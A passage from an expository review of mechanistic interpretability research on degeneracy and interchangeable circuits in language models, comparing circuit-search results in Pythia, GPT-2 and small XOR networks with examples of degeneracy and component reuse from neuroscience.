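An undamaged model can also use several routes to an answer at the same time. In *How to think step-by-step*, Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied Llama-2 7B as it reasoned about invented creatures. In one problem, tumpuses are bright, lempuses are tumpuses and Max is a lempus, and the model has to work out whether Max is bright. It writes out its reasoning before it answers.

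Dutta and colleagues looked for heads whose output, translated directly into words, favored the correct next word of the reasoning. At most steps of the reasoning they found several such heads, all in the second half of the model. They then traced where these heads got the word. Some routes led back to the question, some to the reasoning the model had already written, and some to the worked examples at the start of the prompt. The last kind is unreliable, because the same creature can have a different role in an example.

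Because the sources differ, Dutta and colleagues conclude that the routes implement different algorithms. Makou and colleagues cite these routes as a direct example of functionally interchangeable circuits. They distinguish such circuits from the Hydra effect, in which a part compensates only after an intervention.

Interchangeable circuits must each be able to produce the answer without the others, and Dutta and colleagues did not test this. They searched for the routes without switching any of them off, to avoid setting off self-repair. Suppose the strongest wrong answer has a score of 5. If two routes each add 6 to the right answer's score, either is enough alone, but if each adds 3, the model needs both. An observer would find two heads writing the same word in either case.

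| Each route adds | Both routes | One route removed | Answer after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 | 6 | Right, since 6 is more than 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | Wrong, since 3 is less than 5 |

In the first row, the behavior survives without any self-repair. The score falls by the full 6 points, so the direct and total effects are equal, but the remaining route is still strong enough to produce the correct answer. A correct answer after an ablation is therefore not evidence that another part has changed what it does.

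The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes other studies in which a model works toward an answer directly from the question while also following the written steps, and the two routes converge in later layers. Each route may well add only partial support for the same answer, so here too we would need to know what each can do alone.

Wang and colleagues consider a case in which two separate circuits run in parallel and the model needs only one of them to produce a behavior. A researcher who finds the first circuit can reproduce the behavior perfectly and never notice the second. If the behavior survives when the researcher removes the first circuit from the full model, that is a sign that another circuit was missed.

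*Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports both halves of this test for 16 prompts in the style of simple children's stories. With 20 neurons per circuit, 14 of the 16 circuits reproduced at least 95% of the probability the full model gave the next word. Removing the circuit cut that probability at least fivefold for 11 prompts. For some others, including ones that should continue with "mirror" or "read", a small circuit reproduced the prediction, but much of the probability remained without it. These are better candidates for sufficient routes than those in Llama-2, though the test does not show whether the second route was already active or responded to the removal.

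Not every behavior has an obvious backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for a backup to the circuits that four models use for animacy, the distinction between living and nonliving things. In each model, the researchers removed the smallest circuit that preserved at least 85% of performance, then ran the same search on the remaining connections. The resulting circuits performed close to zero. The researchers also found no backup when they removed only the 20 most necessary connections. They note that one could still exist if it were spread over many more connections, or if it appeared only with different data or a different measure of success.

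## Many different circuits found for one copying task

Two searches of the same network can return different circuits for the same behavior. The network may have several mechanisms that can each produce the behavior, like the calculator's product table and its repeated addition, or the circuits may be different descriptions of a single mechanism. Only the first would be degeneracy, but the circuits can look just as different in the second case.

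A simplified example shows how one mechanism can yield several circuits. Suppose an answer needs a score of at least 10 to be correct. One large connection supplies 8 points and three minor connections supply 2 points each, for a total of 14. A search that deletes connections one at a time can delete any two of the minor ones but must then keep the third. Which one survives depends on the order of testing or on small differences between the inputs. Three runs could therefore return three different circuits, any two of which share only one third of their combined connections, although the large connection supplies 8 of the 10 points in each.

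Makou and colleagues studied this kind of variation in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They kept the task fixed and changed only how common its words were.

### The copying task

Each text begins with five unrelated words and a target word. Ten more words follow, and then the first five again. The model has to predict the target, which it can do by finding where the five words appeared earlier and copying the word that came next.

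Each text uses words from only one frequency band, a group of words about equally common in Pythia's training data. The main experiment used four bands, plus a control condition that drew on all four and favored the more common words. All words were lowercase, and every band had the same mix of word lengths. The four larger models were at least 92.9% accurate in every band, but the 70M model was only 30% to 67% accurate.

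Makou and colleagues searched for circuits with an algorithm called ACDC. It requires a corrupted version of each text, which they made by replacing the five repeated words with random ones. ACDC goes through the connections between components one by one, replacing the signal on each with the signal from the corrupted text. If the output changes by less than a set threshold, it permanently deletes the connection. They ran the search three times for each condition in each model, drawing new words each time, which produced 75 circuits. The circuits from the 1.4B model kept an average of 2.8% of the model's roughly 80,600 connections.

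### Different connections, similar performance

In the 1.4B model, two circuits for different word-frequency bands had an average overlap of 0.366. Two circuits for the same band overlapped only slightly more, at 0.385, so most of the variation was unrelated to word frequency. The small gap was statistically reliable, and the other models had similar gaps. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words also tended to be bigger.

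To test whether these differences mean that the models copy rare words by a different mechanism, Makou and colleagues ran each circuit on the other bands' texts. In the models larger than 70M, the average accuracy for each model was between 0.88 and 0.96 on the circuits' own bands and between 0.86 and 0.95 on the others. They call this mismatch, in which circuits differ in structure but perform about equally well, "phantom specialization".

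Circuits transferred better in one direction than in the other. In the 1.4B model, circuits for the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common bands, while circuits for the more common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to circuit size, since the larger circuits contain most of the connections in the smaller ones.

In the 1.4B model, the connections that appeared in the circuits for all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy. But the connections that appeared in at least three of the five recovered at least 99% in every model above 70M. These connections included the known copying mechanism, in which induction heads rely on earlier heads that attend to the previous token.

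Another test took connections from one band's circuit and added them to the connections shared by all five conditions. The additions improved accuracy on other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on the band they came from. Makou and colleagues describe the additions as connections found for one band only, but they report elsewhere that such connections contribute almost nothing. The improvements here equal the whole difference between the shared connections and the full circuits, so the additions probably included everything in the band's circuit outside the shared connections. Either way, the added connections were not very specific to one band.

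An intervention on the full models supports the same conclusion. Makou and colleagues took the model's internal state at the final token of one text and put it into another text from a different band. In models larger than 70M, the model then gave the first text's target at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both texts came from the same band. This evidence is limited because the figures come from the layer where the swap worked best, which was layer 21 of 24 in the 1.4B model, and by then the state may already contain the answer. The result shows that the bands store the answer in a compatible form, but not that they reach it in the same way.

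### Scoring components instead of connections

Suppose a head sends its output to 100 later components and the search keeps five of those connections. Only those five carry their normal signal in edge-level scoring, but all 100 do in source-level scoring, because the head is the source of at least one selected connection.

The universal core's accuracy depended heavily on the scoring method. Across the five models, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.62 with edge-level scoring and from 0.51 to 0.99 with source-level scoring. Switching to source-level scoring raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest.

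Source-level scoring is reasonable if the claim is only that these components are enough. It cannot support a claim about particular connections, and it makes missing connections in a core hard to notice. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites earlier work by Miller and colleagues that makes a similar point, that a circuit's score depends on the researcher's choices as well as on the circuit.

### A control with two known routes

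If every circuit transfers, the test may be unable to detect a real difference. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of each prompt indicated whether the model should copy from the prompt, as before, or ignore it and answer from a table memorized in training.

Seven of ten models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating attention heads damaged copying but spared the memorized answers, while ablating MLP blocks did the reverse. So before searching for circuits, the researchers knew that these six models had two routes.

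The search detected the difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The test can therefore distinguish two routes when one relies on attention and the other on MLP blocks. It might miss a subtler difference, such as two groups of heads that copy in slightly different ways.

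Makou and colleagues repeated the main comparison on subject–verb agreement. After a phrase like "The manager near the doctors", the model has to rank "is" above "are" even though the nearer noun is plural. Circuits from different bands again contained different connections, but they did at most 0.019 better on their own band than on the others, and this advantage was statistically reliable in only one model. Circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, and in four of the five models the direction of better transfer was the reverse of that in copying. The size and transfer patterns found in copying may therefore be specific to that task.

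### One mechanism or several

Makou and colleagues distinguish three possible sources of the variation. The search may be unstable, several subgraphs may pass the same tests, or the model may have several independent pathways. They conclude that their evidence directly supports the first two but is only consistent with the third, since confirming it would require ablating several circuits in the same model.

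One of the paper's own results counts against fully independent pathways. Removing a circuit and keeping everything else reduced accuracy to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to at most one text in 225 for the other six. If the pathways were independent, the models could still copy after losing one of them. Any alternative route must therefore depend on connections that the removed circuit also contains. The most likely interpretation is a single copying mechanism with many replaceable connections.

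This conclusion covers one model family, two tasks and mainly one search algorithm, though results from a second algorithm also showed no consistent advantage for a circuit's own band. In most models, the transfer test could have missed an advantage of one or two percentage points. ACDC keeps or deletes a connection for the whole text at once, so the bands could use the same connection at different positions without the test showing it. The test could also miss differences in which features the bands use within the same component.

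The prediction did settle later for rare words, at 78% to 90% of the model's depth, compared with 61% to 72% for common ones. So a model can settle its prediction in later layers for some inputs without using a separate circuit for them.

### Thousands of explanations for a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation ever passes the usual tests, which would make it identifiable. They used networks small enough to check every possible circuit and trained them on logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

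Méloux and colleagues studied an XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons and only 18 connections. They ran every possible circuit in it as a separate network, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron as a logic gate by choosing a cutoff above which its activation counts as 1. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. When they started instead from two candidate algorithms, 159 ways of mapping one or the other onto the network passed every intervention test.

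A second XOR network had 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 interpretations. Interpretations of the same circuit can conflict. In one circuit, both first-layer neurons are most active when the inputs are 0 and 0, less active when one input is 1, and least active when both are 1. If the cutoff for counting a neuron as on is low, the neuron is off only when both inputs are 1, so it seems to compute "not both". If the cutoff is high, the neuron is on only when both inputs are 0, so it seems to compute "neither". Either neuron can be assigned either role.

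| Inputs | Interpretation A: neuron 1 "not both", neuron 2 "neither" | Interpretation B: neuron 1 "neither", neuron 2 "not both" | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

In both interpretations, a neuron in the next layer is off only when "not both" is true and "neither" is false. The output neuron reverses this, which gives XOR. The weights and activations are identical, so the two interpretations describe one mechanism.

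The 85 circuits are harder to classify. Each can compute XOR with the rest of the network removed, but all must fit within 18 connections and end at the same output neuron, so most must overlap heavily. Running them in isolation also does not show which ones the intact network relies on.

When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of interpretations, but only up to four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

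Nobody can enumerate the circuits of a language model in this way, but researchers can avoid reporting only the first one they find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes showing the whole class of explanations that pass the tests. Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches and keeping only the connections that most of them return. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* applies a similar rule to inputs. It finds a circuit for each input and counts a component as part of the task's circuit only if it appears in a chosen share of them.

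### Searching for circuits that share almost nothing

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately looked for alternative circuits by training a search that penalizes reusing connections from circuits it has already found. On the task of naming a sentence's indirect object, the search found two circuits in GPT-2, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. They shared only 96, or 4.1% of the distinct connections in the two circuits, yet each got every answer right with all other connections set to zero.

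Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms coexist in normal operation, unlike backup heads, which matter mainly after damage. Their removal test makes this doubtful. Deleting either circuit from the full model cut accuracy to about 46%, no better than guessing between the two names, even though more than 90% of the other circuit's connections were still in place. Perhaps the 96 shared connections are essential, or perhaps each circuit works only when the rest of the model is inactive. The result shows that the model contains very different subgraphs that are each sufficient in isolation, but under either explanation it does not show that two independent routes are at work in the intact model.

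They also argue that circuits with little overlap arise naturally from superposition, and describe the results of Méloux and colleagues as foundational evidence for this. That description is hard to accept, because Méloux and colleagues did not count features or measure overlapping directions, and a network with two inputs and three neurons per layer has no obvious shortage of dimensions. Many circuits can pass the tests even without superposition. Even where superposition increases the number of candidate circuits, we would still have to ablate them to learn whether the model has several routes.

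### When a different prompt changes the computation

In the Pythia study, changing the words in the prompt did not change how the model found the answer. Other changes to a prompt can alter the information the model can use.

Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, examined the tendency of language models to repeat a passage over and over, which looks even more uniform than copying. They gave Pythia-1.4B the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 sentences and always took the most likely next token. The model fell into a loop in 82% of cases. They then wrote a second prompt for each loop that contained the looping text twice. Both prompts led to the same output.

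The model reached that output differently for the two kinds of prompt. It was confident from the start after natural prompts, but much less confident at first after prompts with two copies. One head promoted the loop after natural prompts and suppressed it after copied ones, while another contributed only after copied ones. When Mahaut and Franzon chose tokens partly at random, loops from copied prompts kept much the same text if the prompt contained several repetitions. Loops from natural prompts also continued, but with different text.

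Two other heads contributed in both conditions. After natural prompts, their contribution peaked only at the second repetition, when there were two copies to work from. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that the repetitions then activate the copying behavior, which may continue a loop that something else started.

This is better evidence for several mechanisms than a difference between circuits alone, because the model's confidence and its response to randomness also differed. But Mahaut and Franzon inferred each head's contribution from its output and did not ablate the heads, so we do not know whether either mechanism could sustain a loop without the other. The 70M model relied heavily on the same two heads for both kinds of prompt.

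The circuits for naming the indirect object also vary with the wording of the prompt. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a circuit for each prompt by working out which signals caused each head to attend where it did. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits fell into two groups according to the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, they fell into smaller groups according to the wording of the sentence.

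The same name-mover head appeared in both of GPT-2's groups, a case of component reuse, but it received different signals in each. In a sentence that starts with "Jack and Kelly" and continues with Jack giving something, the answer is the second name. Four heads marked "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. When the answer was the first name, that cue was useless, and the name-mover head received more general signals about parallel or repeated structure. However, a language model wrote the descriptions of these signals, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive rather than conclusive.

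They also did not test whether a circuit for one kind of prompt works on another. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) ran such tests in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, using 136 pairs of variants of the same task, across four tasks and three models.

| Task | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
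| Recalling which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Copying from a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |

All the copying circuits transferred, which agrees with the Pythia study. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the strongest evidence of different mechanisms within one task. Transfer in only one direction is ambiguous, because one mechanism may include the other or the two may only partly overlap.

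Rai and colleagues also found a case that could lead to the opposite mistake, treating two mechanisms as one. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for addition failed on the box task, and the circuit for the box task did poorly on addition. But a search on a mixture of the two tasks returned a single circuit that preserved 92% of the model's performance on addition and 70% on the box task. An analyst who thought the mixture was one task could have taken this circuit for one mechanism.

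Whether mechanisms for different prompts are degenerate depends on how broadly we define the behavior. If the behavior is naming the indirect object in any sentence, two different circuits that handle different sentences count as degenerate because both do this. If the behavior is completing one particular sentence, they are degenerate only if both can complete it. When one circuit fails on the other's sentences, that is evidence that the mechanisms differ, but it also shows that the first cannot replace the second on those sentences.

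### Three meanings of "degenerate"

Makou and colleagues call the interchangeable circuits in their study a form of degeneracy and compare them to degeneracy in biology. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the word for the fact that many settings of a network's weights can implement the same function.

| Use of the word | What differs | What stays the same | Evidence needed |
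|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Structures | A function, in some conditions | Each structure can perform the function without the other |
| Network weights | Settings of the weights | The function the network computes | The outputs match after the weights change |
| Circuit search | Subgraphs of one network with fixed weights | Performance on the test | Different circuits pass the same tests |

An attention head's weights are degenerate in this sense. Two of its weight matrices affect its output only through their product, so doubling one and halving the other leaves the output unchanged.

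The same freedom exists in a very small network that multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, because only their product affects the output. If the output should equal the input, the loss for an input of 1 is (ab − 1)². Every setting with ab = 1 copies the input perfectly, including (1, 1) and (2, 1/2).

Singular learning theory, a mathematical account of learning in models with this kind of freedom, measures it by asking how quickly the set of good solutions shrinks as we demand a lower loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings near a solution whose loss is within ε of the minimum. The local learning coefficient is

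λ = the limit, as ε approaches 0, of ε · d(log V)/dε.

If V(ε) is proportional to a power of ε, λ is the exponent. In the example, the good settings near (1, 1) form a strip along the curve ab = 1. The strip's width is proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2. If both weights had to equal 1, with a loss of (a − 1)² + (b − 1)², the good settings would form a disk with area πε, and λ would be 1. In such simple cases, 2λ is the number of weights that effectively matter, which is one for the strip and two for the disk. A smaller λ therefore means more degeneracy, and the theory predicts that learning favors more degenerate solutions.

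Trained networks are rarely at an exact minimum, and researchers usually want to treat nearly identical functions as the same. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore compare a network's outputs with those of the original network, and measure λ at a chosen ε instead of taking the limit as ε goes to zero. How to choose ε remains an open problem, similar to deciding how closely a circuit must match the full model.

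A network can have degenerate weights without having several routes from input to output. The network that multiplies by a and b has infinitely many equivalent settings, but only one path, so cutting it disconnects the output from the input. Having several routes can itself make weights degenerate, however. If two neurons always have the same activation and feed the same output, only the sum of their output weights matters, so lowering one weight and raising the other by the same amount changes nothing in the output. Bushnaq and colleagues list this kind of dependence between activations as one of three sources of freedom in the weights.

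ACDC deletes connections without changing the weights, so a connection is dispensable only if something else in the trained network carries enough of the same signal. Makou and colleagues cite the freedom in the weights to help explain why ACDC can delete so many individual connections, but the existence of other weights that would compute the same function doesn't make a connection dispensable in the network as trained.

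## Precedents from the brain: reused regions, interchangeable circuits and mixed-response neurons

Brain research has well-studied examples of both degeneracy and component reuse, but they come from very different experiments. Some track blood flow in regions that contain millions of neurons, some simulate a circuit of three cells, and some record single neurons while a monkey performs a task. What the experimenters measured determines which relation a case can be a precedent for.

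### One region, many uses

Broca's area, a region in the left frontal lobe, is best known for its role in producing speech. In *Neural reuse* (2010), Anderson lists studies in which it was also active when people prepared or imagined movements, recognized or imitated actions, and listened to music.

Anderson argues that such cases are normal. In his theory, evolution tends to build new abilities out of existing circuits, which often keep their earlier functions. He distinguishes a circuit's "working", the computation it performs, from its "uses", the abilities to which that computation contributes. A circuit gains new uses without changing its working. This is the kind of component reuse found in GPT-2 Medium's mover heads, which copy both names and colors.

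One of Anderson's examples concerns numbers. People who have to say whether a number is odd or even respond faster to large numbers on their right and to small numbers on their left. People also place the midpoint of a row of digits too far left if the digits are 2s and too far right if they are 9s. One explanation he reports is that people picture numbers along a line and move along it with a circuit that normally shifts attention from one place to another. If so, the circuit does the same thing for numbers as for places.

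To find out how common reuse is, Anderson pooled 1,469 experiments that used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood flow. Each experiment subtracted activity during a control task from activity during the task of interest. In a language experiment, for example, this should remove the activity involved in merely seeing the words. The tasks came from eleven domains, including language, memory, vision and performing actions.

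Anderson divided the cortex into 998 small regions and counted the domains in which each was active. Of the 968 regions that were active in at least one experiment, 889 (92%) were active in two or more domains, and the average was 4.3 domains. When he used 66 larger regions instead, the average was 9.1.

These results would be surprising if each region served a single domain, but the 92% is less impressive than it looks. The data contained 10,701 activations, or about 11 for each active region. If activations fell at random and all eleven domains were equally common, a region with 11 activations would cover

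11 × (1 − (10/11)¹¹) ≈ 7.1

domains on average. This is only a rough comparison, because some domains and regions had many more activations than others. Still, almost any region with that many activations would pass a test that requires only two domains, and an average of 4.3 leaves room for a fair amount of specialization.

Anderson's theory also predicts that older regions have more uses, because they have been available for longer. Assuming, as a simplification, that regions nearer the back of the brain are older, he found that regions farther forward were active in fewer tasks (a correlation of −0.41) and, in another analysis, in fewer domains (−0.31). The theory also predicts that newer abilities draw on more scattered regions, because the useful parts need not be next to each other. Language was the most scattered of the domains he tested. Different domains also shared many regions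 but combined them in different patterns, as we would expect if the brain puts the same parts together in different ways.

### What activity in a region leaves open

The human cortex has roughly 16 billion neurons, so each of Anderson's 998 regions contains about 16 million on average. He assigned each activation to the region with the nearest center, if that center was within 13 millimeters. Language and music could therefore activate the same region through entirely separate groups of neurons or through the same neurons. The scans cannot distinguish these possibilities, so they are not evidence that single neurons are polysemantic, or even that single neurons serve several tasks.

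de Wit and Matheson (2022), in *Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience*, acknowledge that finer divisions of the brain may reduce the measured amount of reuse, but argue that it does not disappear. They cite neurons in the roundworm *C. elegans* that take part in either sensing or movement, depending on what the worm is doing. That is reuse at the level of single cells, but the evidence comes from studying those cells, and we could not have inferred it from human brain scans.

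A region can also be active without contributing to the task, just as GPT-2 Medium's inhibition heads are active but contribute nothing useful when the model has to name a color. Interventions give better evidence that a region contributes, and Anderson cites two on the left angular gyrus, a region toward the back of the brain. Electrical stimulation of one site there disrupted both arithmetic and awareness of the fingers. In another experiment, magnetic pulses through the skull disrupted finger awareness and the ability to compare magnitudes.

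These results make it likely that the region contributes to both abilities. But the stimulation affects many neurons at once, so the two abilities may depend on different neurons or different operations.

De Wit and Matheson note that damage to the left hemisphere often impairs both language and skilled movement. This is weak evidence that language and movement share a region, because a stroke can easily destroy two neighboring areas with separate functions. De Wit and Matheson also report that therapy for arm movements has improved the language of some stroke patients. That is harder to explain by damage to neighboring areas, although the therapy may have general benefits.

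If tasks share circuits, they should interfere with each other when a person attempts them together. Anderson replies that natural environments rarely present all their problems at once, and that people do struggle when many demands coincide, such as when operating complex machinery. In the conflict he describes, tasks compete for a shared circuit, as two jobs can compete for one attention head's limited attention.

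### Many settings, one stomach rhythm

Biologists usually take their definition of degeneracy from a 2001 review by Edelman and Gally. Rathour and Narayanan (2019), in *Degeneracy in hippocampal physiology and plasticity*, quote it as the ability of structurally different elements "to perform the same function or yield the same output". A standard example is the genetic code, in which several DNA codons can encode the same amino acid. Edelman and Gally found degeneracy at every level of biology and argued that natural selection requires it and inevitably produces it.

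The definition allows the different elements to belong to different individuals, as they do in the best-known example from a nervous system.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) studied the pyloric rhythm, which a small group of neurons produces to drive part of the stomach in lobsters and crabs. In every cycle, a pacemaker group fires a burst, followed by a neuron called LP and then by a group called PY. The pacemaker inhibits LP and PY, which fire on the rebound when the inhibition wears off. It acts on each through a fast and a slow synapse (connections between neurons), so the strengths of these synapses help determine whether LP or PY recovers first.

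Prinz and colleagues used a simplified model with one cell each for the pacemaker, LP and PY, connected by seven synapses. They had five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, which differed in their electrical properties, giving 5 × 5 × 6 = 150 combinations of cells. Four synapses could have any of five strengths and the other three any of six, from zero (no synapse) to strong enough to dominate the receiving cell, giving 5⁴ × 6³ = 135,000 combinations of synapses. They simulated every combination of cells with every combination of synapses.

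| Requirement | Networks | Share of all networks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,250,000 | 100% |
| The three cells burst in the right order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| The rhythm also falls within the normal range on 15 measures | 452,516 | 2.2% |

The 15 measures included the length of the cycle and of each burst. Prinz and colleagues set the normal ranges at two standard deviations on either side of the average in recordings from 99 lobsters.

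The networks with normal rhythms differed widely. All 150 combinations of cells could produce one, and six of the seven synapses took every strength tested. The exception was the synapse from LP to PY, which was weak in 99.9% of the successful networks. In one pair of networks with very similar rhythms, every conductance that Prinz and colleagues displayed for comparison differed by at least a factor of three. (A conductance measures how easily current flows through a cell's membrane or a synapse.)

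To check whether a loose definition of a normal rhythm explained the variation, Prinz and colleagues picked three normal networks, one fast, one medium and one slow, and looked for others that came within 10% of each on all 15 measures. They found between 207 and 633 matches for each, and most synapses still varied over the full range. In a later model, from *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026), seven of 15 parameters spanned more than 94% of their allowed range even though the rhythms had to have similar timing.

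The settings still matter. Networks with identical synapses but different cells could produce completely different rhythms, and almost 98% of all combinations failed. A synapse can have nearly any strength, but only if the rest of the network suits it. The 2.2% success rate depends on which strengths and cells the experimenters chose to test, so it is not the chance that an arbitrary circuit would work.

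Each of the 452,516 networks is a complete circuit with its own settings, and none contains another as a backup. They are therefore more like separately trained language models that copy words equally well with different weights than like two copying circuits inside one model. The comparison with weights is not exact, because a synapse with a strength of zero is missing, so some of the networks also differ in wiring.

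Living lobsters may not vary as much as the models. Prinz and colleagues cite measurements in which the same neuron had currents several times larger in some animals than in others. They also point out that a real circuit has to keep working under the influence of many chemical signals, which could rule out some of the settings that succeeded in the model. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, question whether a database of models can adequately answer this kind of question. Bernard (2023), in *Brain's Best Kept Secret*, regards later recordings as confirmation. He also reports that the rhythm stays stable in some animals as the temperature rises but not in others. We would expect this of degenerate circuits, since exact duplicates would all fail at the same temperature.

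Bernard is mainly concerned that such variation can make averages misleading. He imagines an imprecise machine that computes the square root of 4 and returns about 2 half the time and about −2 the other half. The average is close to 0, which is not a square root of 4. Similarly, a drug that blocks one current might disrupt the rhythm in one animal and have no effect in another, and the average effect would describe neither. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) avoids relying on a single typical model. It generates 100 models with different settings but similar rhythms, then tests how well each tolerates changes.

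### Differences between people and alternatives within one person

Human studies of degeneracy also often compare individuals. De Wit and Matheson describe an experiment in which native Chinese and English speakers did simple arithmetic with the same numerals. The two groups performed equally well, but their patterns of brain activity differed markedly. If the active regions were doing the arithmetic, different regions can support it in different people. The experiment does not show that anyone could have switched to the other group's regions.

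Their example of degeneracy within one person comes from sighted volunteers who wore blindfolds during five days of intensive braille training. Magnetic stimulation afterwards showed that the volunteers' visual cortex had become causally involved in touch, although sighted people normally manage touch without it. The same person can therefore rely on different parts of the brain for touch at different times.

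This is closer to two circuits in one model, but the volunteers may have replaced one route with another instead of having both at once. If their original route could still have handled the whole task, disturbing the visual cortex should have done little harm. Their skill had presumably changed too, so their behavior before and after the training may have differed slightly.

Rathour and Narayanan give an example in which the two kinds of degeneracy are easier to separate. Some neurons in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, resonate, meaning they respond most strongly to input at a particular frequency. Several kinds of channel in the cell membrane can cause this, including HCN channels and T-type calcium channels. Suppose three neurons resonate, one with enough of both kinds of channel and two with only one kind each.

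| Channels present | After removing HCN | After removing T-type calcium | After removing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Resonates | Resonates | Does not resonate |
| HCN only | Does not resonate | Resonates | Does not resonate |
| T-type calcium only | Resonates | Does not resonate | Does not resonate |

The two neurons with only one kind of channel show that different structures can produce the same property. Only the neuron with both kinds has a backup, because either kind is enough to produce resonance. Rathour and Narayanan therefore call it a misconception that a degenerate system must be able to compensate for the loss of any part. Removing HCN channels from the second neuron would eliminate its resonance, but this would not show that resonance always requires HCN channels.

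The lobster models and the arithmetic study compare cases like the second and third neurons, but showing that one language model has several interchangeable circuits requires a case like the first.

### Many regions and many functions

The lobster's stomach circuit is also an example of component reuse. Kelso mentions it among circuits that take part in several functions, and Prinz and colleagues note that it generates many different patterns under different chemical signals. Experimenters applied chemicals to the circuit to establish that it can produce many rhythms. To support the claim that many versions of the circuit can produce the same rhythm, they had to compare circuits with different settings.

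Price and Friston, in papers from 2002 and 2005, apply this combination to the human brain. They propose a many-to-many mapping between regions and functions, in which one region can contribute to several functions and several sets of regions can each support the same function. Mesulam had already written in 1990, in a passage Anderson quotes, that each behavior has several sites in the brain and each site serves several behaviors. He called this arrangement "degenerate", so his use of the word also covers component reuse.

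Studies of brain damage are harder to interpret if the brain has both component reuse and degeneracy than if it has only one. For example, region A might contribute to both reading words aloud and naming pictures, while region B can support reading but not naming.

| Damaged region | Reading | Naming pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | Normal | Normal |
| A | Normal, using B | Impaired |
| B | Normal, using A | Normal |
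| A and B | Impaired | Impaired |

A researcher who saw only patients with damage to A would conclude that it serves only naming, because degeneracy in reading would hide A's second use. Damage to B alone would seem harmless, like deleting one of the calculator's two product routes.

Brain scans have the opposite weakness. If A is active while healthy people read and while they name pictures, that suggests two uses, but the scan cannot show whether either task depends on A. Frisch (2014) explains in *How cognitive neuroscience could be more biological* that researchers such as Price and Friston treat the two methods as complementary, because scans provide correlations and damage provides evidence of causes. For instance, a researcher could scan patients who still read normally without A. If B was active, it would be a good candidate for the alternative route, and temporarily disrupting B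 would test whether those patients relied on it.

Frisch is skeptical of drawing conclusions about single functions from brain damage. Damage hardly ever removes one ability completely while leaving all others intact. A patient may be able to say a word in conversation but not when asked to name a picture, and two patients may have the same symptom for different reasons.

The brain also changes after damage. Frisch notes that a slowly growing tumor can reach several centimeters without any obvious loss of mental ability, and that seizures can be the first sign of it. The healthy brain may already have had other regions that could do the work, or those regions may have learned to do it as the tumor grew. GPT-2 Small's backup heads, by contrast, take over within a single run, with no change to the weights, so we can rule out new learning.

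De Wit and Matheson question the idea that healthy brain tissue gives up its old function to take over the lost one. If it did, patients should lose some other ability as they recover, but the literature seems to contain few reports of such losses.

### Whether a region keeps one operation

A region that serves many tasks may still perform only one operation. Perhaps "language", "action" and "music" are the wrong terms for what Broca's area does. Suppose, for illustration, that it puts items in order. Sentences, movements and melodies all have an order, so all three would need this operation. If other regions also work this way, researchers could still hope to give each one a single accurate label.

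Anderson's distinction between workings and uses depends on this possibility, and he offers some evidence for it. Newer abilities use scattered regions of the brain. If any small patch of cortex could do any job, the brain could save wiring by building these abilities from neighboring regions, so the scattering suggests that circuits have particular strengths that limit what they can do.

A useful description has to predict something new, because it is easy to find one that fits everything. "Processes information" would cover every task that has ever activated Broca's area, but it would be uninformative. Merullo and colleagues met this standard when they used what they knew about names to correctly predict how mover heads would respond to a changed signal about colors.

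De Wit and Matheson doubt that such descriptions exist for brain regions in general. On the view they call weak contextualism, a region may do different things in different tasks, so we can say what it does only relative to a task. They defend a stronger version, in which even the division of the brain into working parts changes with the task, leaving no fixed part to which we could assign a fixed operation.

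In one experiment, people watched videos while looking for either humans or vehicles. Responses almost everywhere in the cortex shifted toward whatever the viewers were looking for. In people who have been blind from birth, the visual cortex responds to the grammar of spoken sentences and the difficulty of equations.

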